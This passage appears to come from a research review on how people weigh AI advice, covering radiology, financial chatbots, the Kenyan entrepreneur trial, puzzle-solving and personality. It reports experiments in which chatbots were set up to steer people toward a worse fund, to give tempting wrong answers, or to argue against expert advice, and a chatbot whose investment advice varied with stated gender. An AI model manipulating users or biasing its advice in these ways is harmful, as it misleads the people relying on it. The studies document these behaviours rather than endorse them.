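An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both their own evidence (d = 1) and the AI's (b = 1). The radiologists' behaviour fitted d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 50% likely, and the AI's evidence should quadruple the odds. An ideal reasoner would move to 80%, but a radiologist with b = 0.26 moves only to 59%.

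The harm came from the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe in their model. The radiologists treated the AI's evidence as new, although much of it came from the X-ray they had already read. For example, if a radiologist and the AI both detect the same faint shadow, the radiologist may already have allowed for it and still take the AI's 30% as a further reason for concern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered theirs. Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

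The radiologists differed in how much weight they gave the AI, and only 48% of them became more accurate with it. Radiologists differ at least as much at work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lung. Some rejected half of the cases the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. This was not an experiment, and how often a radiologist agreed with the AI does not show which of them was right.

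### Does a radiologist's skill predict their gain?

In 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reported that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted which of 140 of the radiologists benefited from AI, whereas in the age-guessing experiment the less skilled gained most. The relationship between skill and benefit was not statistically significant when the team measured the two on different patients. Weaker radiologists did appear to benefit more when the team measured both on the same patients, but that was due to chance, because a radiologist who happens to judge a case badly without AI will usually judge it better the next time, with or without help.

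Martin (2026), one of the researchers behind the age-guessing experiment, returned to these data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysing all 227 radiologists with the same definitions of ability and calibration as before. For each patient, Martin measured a radiologist's skills only on the other patients, to avoid the same illusion. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. Both figures are high because many of the 15 possible findings are uncommon, so a radiologist is often right just by saying that a finding is absent.

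When Martin looked at ability alone, less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but the result just missed statistical significance. Calibration alone did not predict improvement. When Martin considered the two together, both did. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation higher in ability improved by 0.685 points less, and among equally able radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated improved by 0.493 points more.

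Ability and calibration masked each other's effects because they tend to occur together. Well-calibrated radiologists made better use of the AI, but they were also more accurate to begin with, so they had less to gain. The estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two traits, even higher than among the people guessing ages. A radiologist with low ability and good calibration (each one standard deviation from the average) would gain about 1.7 points, and one with high ability and poor calibration would lose about 0.7, but few radiologists fit either description.

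The reanalysis supports the age-guessing result only modestly. The AI removed about one in twenty of the radiologists' errors, so the reanalysis is comparing small gains. Its findings are also associations, and Martin did not register the analysis plan in advance. The estimate for calibration stays positive in the subsamples but is often too uncertain to rule out zero. It falls to 0.337 in a group of 140 that probably matches the earlier team's sample, and to 0.263 when radiologists had the clinical history, as they normally would at work. Two other ways of scoring confidence also gave weaker results. Martin co-authored the original experiment, so he was testing a conclusion he had helped to reach.

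### Good advice that people don't use

Unlike the two experiments above, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) relates each person's gain to how closely they followed a particular recommendation, using the judge-advisor design. In a laboratory at the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. GPT-2, an older language model, had written the rest, and in some cases the whole article. The advice came from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another student.

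Students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.59 and other students' advice a weight of 0.33. ChatGPT's accuracy justified little of this extra weight, since its estimates were off by 27.9 points on average and other students' by 28.1. Always answering 50% would have been off by about 40 points. ChatGPT's performance may have been mediocre partly because the researchers asked it how "real" each article was without explaining that they wanted the proportion written by a human.

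Students who received ChatGPT's advice reduced their average error by about 3 points, from 29.7 to 26.6, while those who received another student's advice reduced theirs by about 1.5. The difference is small because the best weight to give an adviser about as accurate as oneself is around one half, and both groups gave the advice fairly close to that weight.

Fu and Hanaki divided the estimates into thirds by how much weight they gave the advice. The quality of the advice made little difference to accuracy in the lowest third and the most difference in the highest. Good advice improved accuracy mainly for people who used it, partly because advice cannot change the answer of someone who ignores it. It matters more whether students could tell which advice to use. They gave better advice slightly more weight, although nobody told them how good it was. But they may have done so without recognising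 that it was better, because good advice tends to lie close to a sensible first estimate, and students who changed their estimates at all moved proportionally further towards the advice when the gap was small.

Further sessions in 2025, with 133 students, suggest that they often could not recognise accurate advice and relied more on the adviser's reputation. Some received advice from linguists at Japanese universities and gave it a weight of 0.55, while others gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.51. Yet the linguists' estimates were off by about 31 points on average, compared with 28 for ChatGPT, and were about as inaccurate as the students' own first estimates. The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate, which may have made them less careful, but the students did not know that.

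### Deferring more, or knowing when to defer

The age-guessing experiment allows a rough estimate of what more deference alone would have achieved. The AI was right about 76% of the time. On the photographs it got right, people without its advice were right 70% of the time, and the advice raised this by about 14 points, correcting 45% of their mistakes. On the photographs it got wrong, people without its advice were right 53% of the time, and the advice lowered this by 17 points, losing about a third of their right answers. These are net changes, because participants didn't give an answer before seeing the advice.

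In terms of the formula for yes/no tasks, participants accepted 45% of the right advice they needed and 33% of the wrong advice that could hurt them. They gained 6 to 7 points, but would have gained about 10 if they had accepted all the advice and about 23 if they had accepted only the right advice. Knowing when to defer could therefore help much more than simply deferring more, but participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong. Even so, 68% of those with the adviser would have done better by copying it every time.

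People can do better if the adviser helps them see when it is right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, where every AI was right 66% of the time, participants whose AI gave uninformative confidence scores went from 57% to 67% correct, about what they would have scored by copying the AI. Another group, whose AI gave confidence scores that almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, went from 53% to 78%.

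The age-guessing experiment can't fully separate the benefit of knowing when to defer from the benefit of simply deferring more. Four in five participants were overconfident, so the well-calibrated ones were mostly people with less inflated confidence, who would have deferred more anyway. If we combine the estimates for photographs that the AI got right and wrong, one standard deviation less confidence goes with a gain about 1.5 points larger, almost the same as the 1.4 points for better calibration. To separate the two, an experiment would need many underconfident people, who defer readily but don't know how good they are, and Caplin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few to study. Among the radiologists, calibration predicted improvement somewhat better than low confidence did (0.493 points against 0.343, and only the first was statistically significant), but Martin did not test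 whether the two differed.

As the simple model of errors predicts, the gain from deference itself depended mainly on how much better the adviser was than the person. Where the AI guessed ages better than nearly everyone, the people who gained least were mostly those who trusted themselves too much, and deferring more would have helped them almost as much as better judgment. In Osaka, ChatGPT was no better than the students, so they had little to gain except by picking out its better answers. Most radiologists would have matched the specialists more closely by adopting the AI's answers outright, but they also had clinical information that it lacked, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than either. By deferring only partially, they achieved neither result. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most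 cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

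## Who has gained from AI advice in real life?

In the experiments with photographs and X-rays, the researchers gave people the advice, and they only had to answer. In everyday life, people have to find an adviser, ask it a question and act on what it recommends, sometimes at a cost. Few trials measure an outcome such as income, as the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser did. When such a trial finds that some people gain more than others, deference is only one possible cause.

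Advice has to pass through five steps before it changes anyone's life:

1. Access: the person can use an AI adviser.
2. Asking: they bring it a question.
3. Quality: the advice they get is good and suits their situation.
4. Acceptance: they decide to follow it.
5. Carrying out: they do what they decided to do.

Suppose advice is worth £1,000 to anyone who acts on it. In one group, 80% of people have access to an adviser, 75% of those ask for advice, 80% of those who ask accept it, and half of those who accept it act on it. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £240. If only 40% of a second group have access and the other rates are the same, their average gain is £120. It would also be £120 if they had the same access as the first group but accepted advice half as often, or if their advice was worth only £500. A researcher who saw only the average gains could not tell which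 of these differences explained the gap.

A person's willingness to defer mainly affects whether they accept AI advice, and it may also affect whether they ask for it. Access depends more on income and habit, and the quality of the advice depends more on the system and on how well people describe their problem. Following the advice often takes money, time or skill that a willing person may lack.

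### Getting advice and asking for it

Younger and higher-income households took up ChatGPT faster. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* reports this from the browsing records of thousands of households, which show when each first visited the site.

Offering everyone good advice for free does not remove the gap, as a study from before chatbots illustrates. For *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues worked with a large German brokerage that offered free investment advice to about 8,000 randomly selected customers. The recommendations came from portfolio software and were not biased towards products with high commissions. Only about 5% accepted the offer.

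*Good Financial Advice* (2011), the researchers' own summary, reports that customers who accepted the advice were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated. Those whose investments had done worst, and who could have gained most, were less likely to accept. Most of those who accepted followed none of the recommendations, and more than a third acted against them, for example by selling securities that the software had advised them to keep. So out of 8,000 customers, about 400 accepted the advice and fewer than 200 can have followed any of it.

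Investors who followed the advice improved their portfolios, and the least sophisticated improved theirs the most. Following it in full may have seemed too much trouble, since it meant replacing about 75% of a typical portfolio. But these customers were already replacing about 70% of their portfolios every year, so they were willing to trade. In this case the gap arose both in asking for advice and in accepting it, and the people with the most to gain did the least of each.

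Chatbots may make it easier to ask for advice. In July 2026, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, four in five less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. More of those surveyed trusted AI tools (56%) than television and radio (47%) or social media influencers (29%).

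Many of them were also ready to rely heavily on AI. In the survey, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if the advice went wrong. Yet 73% knew that AI could give inaccurate information, and 86% knew they needed to check its sources. The FCA asked about attitudes and habits but did not measure whether anyone's investments did better or worse. The survey also left out people with no interest in investing, who may be missing out the most.

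Most trials of AI advisers can't measure the first two steps well either, because their participants have signed up for a study. In the Kenyan trial, the researchers also sent reminders to use the assistant. High rates of asking in such trials are therefore weak evidence of how many people would seek advice unprompted. The German customers hadn't signed up for anything, which may be one reason why so few responded.

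### Different questions bring different advice

Two people using the same chatbot can receive different advice because they describe their situations differently. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write a message to a chatbot describing their finances and asking how to spend, save and invest. The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life.

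For each year of a simulated person's life, the computer picked a message written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status. It replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's, sent the message to the chatbot and converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The person's job, pay and investment returns then changed as they might in real life before the next year began. The main results come from GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar ones. The researchers have since also used GPT-5.6, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where several of them work.

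The advice was mostly good by the standards of life cycle theory, which describes how people should save while they work and spend in retirement to keep their living standards steady. Many of the respondents had little saved, but following the advice would give almost everyone over 30 substantial savings. Over 99% of people would own shares, mostly through diversified funds. The advice was weaker on details. For instance, it made people cut their spending too sharply when they lost a job, even if they had savings.

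The quality of the advice depended on who wrote the message. Average wealth at retirement was 4–5% higher when the simulation used messages written by men, people with high financial literacy, or people who had already used AI for financial advice. The chatbot recommended that women and people with low financial literacy put less money into shares, and that people new to AI financial advice save less. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where one of the researchers works, reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often mentioned "portfolio" or "crypto".

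Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added a stated gender to messages that did not mention one, to find out how much of the gender gap came from the messages themselves. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shares came from men and women writing different messages. The other third came from the chatbot answering the same message differently depending on the stated gender.

Not all of these gaps are losses, because shares are riskier and a person who wants an emergency fund for household bills may reasonably prefer a safer portfolio that grows less on average. The study also assumes that everyone follows the advice completely, so we can't tell from it who would gain in practice. Even modest differences in how many people follow the advice could matter more than differences in the advice itself. Suppose two groups receive identical advice, and following it doubles a person's wealth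 at retirement. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other follow it, the second group ends up 6.7% richer on average.

The choice of chatbot matters too. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine AI models. Each adviser and model recommended one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the professionals and adapted them less to each client's circumstances, but their caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. With the most cautious model, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average professional recommendation. A typical professional fee of 1% a year would remove almost all of that difference, reducing the clients' total to about £190,300. Some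 newer models recommended more risk than the professionals did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the professionals' overall pattern.

Whether a deferential investor gains from such a model therefore depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who would have paid a professional 1% a year loses almost nothing by following even the most cautious model. Someone who would have left the money in a current account would probably gain, but someone who would have bought a cheap, diversified share fund and held it for 20 years could lose a lot.

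### Accepting the advice

When people do ask an AI adviser about money, it can strongly influence them toward better or worse choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when it was presented as a bank's and the bank's interest was disclosed. People who were paid to promote a fund influenced participants less than the chatbot did.

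*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of personal advice, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a question concerning their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

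Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had talked about personal matters reported that they had followed the chatbot's advice. The control group had talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them reported following its suggestions. People were no less likely to follow high-stakes advice, which the researchers judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Those who rated their problems as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did.

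These figures are self-reported. Some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had, or because they would have done the same thing anyway. Someone who already planned to take up running could truthfully report following a suggestion to exercise more. Comparing with the control group reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people may have plans about their health more often than about their hobbies.

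Religious believers were more likely to follow the advice, with a coefficient of 0.49 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.71) in a model that also accounted for the severity of the problem and the stakes. If that is on the log-odds scale, as is usual in such models, a believer would have about a 79% chance of following the advice where a similar non-believer had 70%. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users also followed it more, but these effects were much smaller, and their intervals only just excluded zero. The researchers found no effect of gender or education.

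Experienced users may therefore have two small advantages where the advice is good. They seem slightly more willing to follow it, and in the simulations of Choukhmane and colleagues their messages got better advice about saving. But Luettgau and colleagues could not tell whether the groups differed in willingness to defer, since younger people, for example, may ask the chatbot about problems that are easier to act on.

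Following the advice more often did not clearly make anyone better off. Well-being was measured with a single score that combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed personal matters scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference.

People who reported following the advice improved more than people who did not, but this was also true among those who had received suggestions about hobbies. Following the suggestions was associated with an advantage of 0.17 on the well-being score in that group, compared with 0.11 among those who had received personal advice. The advice on personal problems is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions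 and to feel better a few weeks later. Simply comparing people who follow AI advice with people who don't would wrongly attribute the difference to the advice.

Two or three weeks is also a short time for career or health advice to have an effect, and each person had only one conversation. The researchers blocked the roughly 0.09% of replies that their software rated as potentially harmful, so the trial does not show what happens when people who defer readily receive dangerous advice.

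### Carrying it out

Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, ran a trial that tested whether an AI adviser helps people appeal against their property tax assessments. They gave 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website with instructions, information about their own case and evidence they could submit. Half of the households also had a chatbot on the site, and 78% of those started a conversation with it.

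The chatbot raised the share of households that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. Assuming it affected only the households that used it, the increase among them was about 12 percentage points. Every household already had the information it needed, so the chatbot seems to have helped people decide how to use it. The effect was smaller among less advantaged households, so the chatbot may have widened an existing gap, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. The main result also measures filing rather than money saved, and some households that filed on their own might otherwise have paid an agent.

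The Kenyan trial measured financial results directly. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The entrepreneurs ran businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half were 26 or younger, and most had a college degree. The researchers randomly assigned 322 of them to get free use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received a standard small-business guide of a kind that people rarely read.

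The researchers asked all the entrepreneurs about their revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They combined the answers into a performance index and, as they had announced in advance, compared entrepreneurs who started below the median with those who started above it.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16), but its effects on low and high performers went in opposite directions. The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the assistant made low performers do nearly 10% worse (8% in the 2024 draft) and may have made high performers do over 15% better.

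These percentages compare people who had the assistant with similar people who had only the guide. The low performers' businesses may still have grown during the trial, but by less than they would have without the assistant. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for making multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.02 for the low performers' loss and for the difference between the groups, but 0.09 for the high performers' gain, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

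The researchers had every message, so they could check each step between asking for advice and carrying it out. The table compares the entrepreneurs who received the assistant.

| | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at least one question | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Typical (median) number of messages sent | 9 | 8.5 |
| Typical (median) number of suggestions received | 13 | 11 |
| Increase in the share who mentioned the AI when describing changes to their business | 1.8 points (not significant) | 10.8 points |
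| Effect on business performance | −0.09 standard deviations | +0.19 standard deviations |

Low and high performers asked about similar topics, and their questions were similar in length. The researchers also trained a program to guess from a person's questions which group they were in. It was right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the program used the assistant's answers instead, it was right 48.2% of the time. This test could have missed a small difference, but these results don't suggest that low performers asked much worse questions or received much worse advice.

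The assistant's advice seemed to influence low performers as well as high performers. Every entrepreneur described the changes they had recently made to their business. A word was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in someone's description if the assistant had used it in its answers to them, after accounting for the words in their own questions.

The groups differed in which suggestions they used. When describing their changes, 39% of low performers who had only the guide mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was almost 12 points higher among those with the assistant. High performers with the assistant described changes more specific to their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power for blackouts. They also used 20% more uncommon words than high performers without it.

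A price cut is easy to make but can easily be a mistake. Suppose a shop buys an item for 70 shillings and sells it for 100, making 30. If it cuts the price by 10%, it makes only 20, so it has to sell 50% more to earn the same profit. If competitors can cut their prices too, it may not sell much more. Good general advice can therefore be bad for a particular shop, and the owner has to be able to tell when it is.

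Low performers seem to have lacked discernment, in the sense used for yes/no tasks, rather than willingness to defer. They acted on advice but chose the wrong advice. Similar people without the assistant did better, so low performers would have gained by ignoring it, and gained more by following only its useful suggestions. In the age-guessing experiment, by contrast, less able people would have gained just by deferring more.

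This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers looked for it after seeing the results, and they relied on what entrepreneurs wrote about their businesses, not on direct observation. Nobody graded each suggestion and checked who followed the good ones. Low performers may also have recognised the better suggestions but been unable to afford them, since buying a generator or gaming accessories takes savings that offering a discount does not. In that case the gap would come from carrying out the advice, and better judgment would not close it. Otis and colleagues do not know whether low performers could learn to choose better or lacked skills that are harder to acquire.

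The researchers' explanation has changed. In the 2024 draft, they suggested that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. For example, one entrepreneur wrote that weak demand was bankrupting a shop, while another wanted to expand a cereal shop that was doing well. The researchers scored each question's difficulty by whether its wording was closer to that of a business in serious trouble or one with few problems. Low performers' questions scored as harder, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.10) when the researchers compared entrepreneurs rather than individual messages. The later analysis, which used the questions' full text, found no clear difference between the groups.

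Familiarity with AI and gender don't seem to explain the gap either. Over a third of the entrepreneurs already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the assistant's effect did not differ detectably between them and the others. It also did not differ detectably between men and women.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to use AI advice well, and that there is some evidence that human coaches can help those who lack it. He thinks the assistant is only "a few tweaks away" from helping the great majority of people, though the trial did not test such changes.

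GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and the systems of 2026 are far more capable. A more capable system might give fewer generic suggestions and ask more questions about the business first. If harmful suggestions became rare, low performers might gain the most. But even a very capable system has little information to work with if an entrepreneur types only a sentence or two, and it can't supply the money to carry out its advice.

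Newer trials could settle this, but their registry entries give no results yet. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) gives half of the participating entrepreneurs in Kampala an AI tool for understanding customers and attracting more of them. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) combines digital tools with messages that compare a firm with others in its industry, which are meant to correct owners' overconfidence. Its final survey is in 2027. A pilot in Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, runs until the end of 2026. For comparison with Kenya, these trials will need to report results separately for strong and weak businesses, because an average effect near zero could again hide gains for one group and losses for the other.

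## Do personality, reasoning ability and education predict who defers?

Some people may follow AI advice more readily than others, and identifying them before the advice helps or harms them would be useful. Researchers have studied whether trust in AI, enjoyment of thinking, intelligence, personality, education and knowledge of AI predict who defers. The most informative experiments use an adviser that is sometimes wrong, so researchers can measure how well people tell good advice from bad as well as how often they follow it.

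### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

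Participants could choose whether to use a GPT-4o chat beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. They also felt more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

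Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". Yet even an assistant that is often wrong could help. If people kept using it in the same way and it were right a share p of the time, they would solve (31.5 + 39.5p)% of the puzzles, which is more than they solve alone if p is above about 0.36. An assistant that is right half of the time would raise their score by about 5 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time would raise it by about 21.

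After the puzzles, participants filled in short questionnaires on their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table shows how the odds in the first experiment changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

| One standard deviation higher in | Odds of opening the chat | Odds of accepting a wrong answer after opening it | Odds of solving the puzzle when the assistant was wrong |
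|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | × 1.64 | × 3.47 | × 0.36 |
| Need for cognition | × 0.65 | × 0.74 (not significant) | × 1.86 |
| Fluid intelligence | × 0.70 (not quite significant) | × 0.23 | × 1.96 |

Some of these associations are large. If a person with average scores accepts a wrong answer 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), someone whose trust is one standard deviation higher would accept it about 93% of the time, and someone whose fluid intelligence is one standard deviation higher would accept it about 48% of the time. People who enjoy thinking opened the chat less often, but once they opened it they accepted wrong answers almost as readily as others. People with a strong desire for definite answers had 2.11 times the odds of accepting the assistant's answers, but did not open the chat more often.

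In one of the other two experiments, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When people solved a puzzle without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not reliably change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In the other experiment, some of the 450 participants earned a bonus for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without the bonus and feedback.

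Trust again predicted reliance in the experiment with the time limit, where each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following the assistant by about 2.5. Neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence had a detectable effect. This could be a failure to replicate the first experiment, or it could be because the analysis combined right and wrong advice. Someone who accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones can accept as many in total as anyone else.

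The pooled data from all three experiments fit the second explanation better. When people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they adopted it 73.2% of the time, replaced it with the right answer 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of adopting the wrong answer instead of correcting it by 4.36. Each standard deviation of need for cognition multiplied those odds by 0.46, and each standard deviation of fluid intelligence by 0.37. In the terms used for yes/no tasks, trust seems to predict how much advice people accept, and fluid intelligence how well they choose which advice to accept.

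### Did the people who followed more also gain more?

Following an assistant that is wrong half of the time helps people when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave report that the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the assistant was right as when it was wrong. This ratio was multiplied by 2.81 for each standard deviation of trust, by 0.83 for each standard deviation of need for cognition, and by 0.69 for each standard deviation of fluid intelligence. The ratio would therefore be about 45 for a person one standard deviation above average in trust and about 6 for a person one standard deviation below. A higher ratio can come from gaining more from right advice, losing more from wrong advice, or both.

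More trusting people seem to have consulted the AI more often. In the experiment with the time limit, Shaw and Nave compared the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice with the 170 who opened it once or never. The frequent users scored about a point higher on the trust scale (4.44 against 3.45), slightly lower on need for cognition (3.36 against 3.57), and the same on fluid intelligence. The analysis seems to have counted each answer as a separate person, which makes these comparisons look more certain than they are.

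Among people without a time limit, frequent users solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Rare users solved 51.5% overall. The two groups would have done about equally well with an assistant that was right half of the time. If it had been right 90% of the time, frequent users would have solved about 74%. Similarly, in the group without bonuses in the third experiment, frequent users would have overtaken rare users once the assistant was right about 36% of the time.

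People chose how often to use the chat, so the frequent users may have differed in other ways. Whether people who are more prone to surrender do better or worse depends on how often the AI is wrong, as in the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed.

People with higher fluid intelligence scores resisted wrong answers better. They could probably also solve more of the puzzles themselves, so they had less to gain from right answers. Almost everybody in the laboratory experiment accepted right answers, which left little room for intelligence to affect whether people did so. A good assistant should therefore narrow the gap between high and low scorers, while one that often makes tempting mistakes should widen it.

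### Enjoying thinking and knowing the subject

Need for cognition predicts how people use AI less reliably than these experiments might suggest. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people could choose whether to use AI on a range of tasks. Their general attitude towards AI predicted their choice (a coefficient of 0.26, p < 0.001), but their need for cognition did not (−0.07, p = 0.50). In a preregistered experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised arithmetic with fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only when asked. In this experiment, people with a higher need for cognition and more confidence did ask for fewer complete answers, while trust in AI made no detectable difference.

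The difference between the two tasks may explain the disagreement. Someone practising fractions loses the practice by asking for the answer, so a person who enjoys thinking has a reason not to ask. On an errand or routine writing, the same person may be glad to save the effort for something more interesting.

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 Python problems, each with a recommendation from an AI chatbot. Eight recommendations were right and six contained deliberate mistakes. Students who knew more about programming followed right recommendations and rejected wrong ones more often (a correlation of 0.37). So did students who were more confident in their programming (0.33) and those who enjoyed thinking about programming problems more (0.37).

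These students did better mostly because they accepted good advice. The less a student knew about programming, the more correct recommendations they rejected (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and underreliance). Nothing the researchers measured beforehand predicted who would follow incorrect ones. The weaker students therefore lost ground by rejecting help they needed, as the less able participants did in the age-guessing experiment.

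With 50 students, all of these estimates are imprecise. The correlation of 0.37 could plausibly be anything from 0.10 to 0.59. The finding that nothing predicted overreliance is even weaker, because six wrong recommendations per student are too few to measure it well.

Greater ability does not seem to make people more or less willing to follow advice in general. Berger and colleagues found no such difference in their ten experiments. The three experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021) did not show that more accurate people relied on an algorithm more than less accurate people did.

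Pitts and colleagues also measured trust before and after the task, and their results cast some doubt on how well trust predicts reliance. Students' general trust in AI beforehand did not predict how much they relied on the chatbot, but those who followed more of its wrong recommendations trusted it more afterward (a correlation of 0.44). Shaw and Nave also asked about trust after the puzzles. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general knowledge questions with advice from a language model. How often they took the advice correlated with their trust in the model on that task (0.58) and in general (0.41), but these trust questions also came at the end.

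People who have just followed an adviser, and have not found out that it was wrong, have a reason to say they trust it, so some of the association between trust and reliance may come from reliance affecting trust. Trust probably affects reliance too, because in the event-planning study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who expressed more confidence in the AI before planning an event later followed its advice more closely.

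### Personality and attachment

Psychologists often describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that agreeable people trusted an AI adviser more but followed its advice less.

In the experiment, 407 participants in the UK read about a fictional city that faced flooding, where experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which gave them arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54–60% changed their minds, depending on the version of the assistant. The versions differed in warmth and in whether they explained things in terms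 of the person's job or hobbies, but neither feature detectably changed the decisions.

Personality made some difference. The researchers measured emotional trust in the assistant and trust in its competence. Conscientious people scored higher on both (standardised coefficients of 0.21 and 0.19), as did agreeable people (0.12 and 0.14). Yet agreeable people were less likely to side with the assistant in their final decision (−0.14). On a rough conversion, someone one standard deviation more agreeable than average would be about 7 percentage points less likely to abandon the experts. Conscientiousness did not significantly predict the decision. Yazan and colleagues suggest that agreeable people held on to the experts' opinion, which would mean they were deferring to the experts instead of the assistant.

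The setting matters for that result. A deferential person has to choose whom to defer to when an AI adviser contradicts experts, but might follow the AI more than others do when it is the only source of advice. The experiment also can't show who gained from the advice, because the budget question had no correct answer.

*Algorithm, expert, or both?* links deference to a different trait, openness. In that experiment, people higher in openness were less likely to change their decision towards the AI's advice, by about 4 percentage points for each point on the openness scale, judging by the other estimates in the same model. Older people also relied on the advice less, by 0.36 percentage points per year of age, and gender made no difference. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, lowered people's chance of changing it by 0.49 percentage points, so being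 30 points more confident had about the same effect as being 40 years older.

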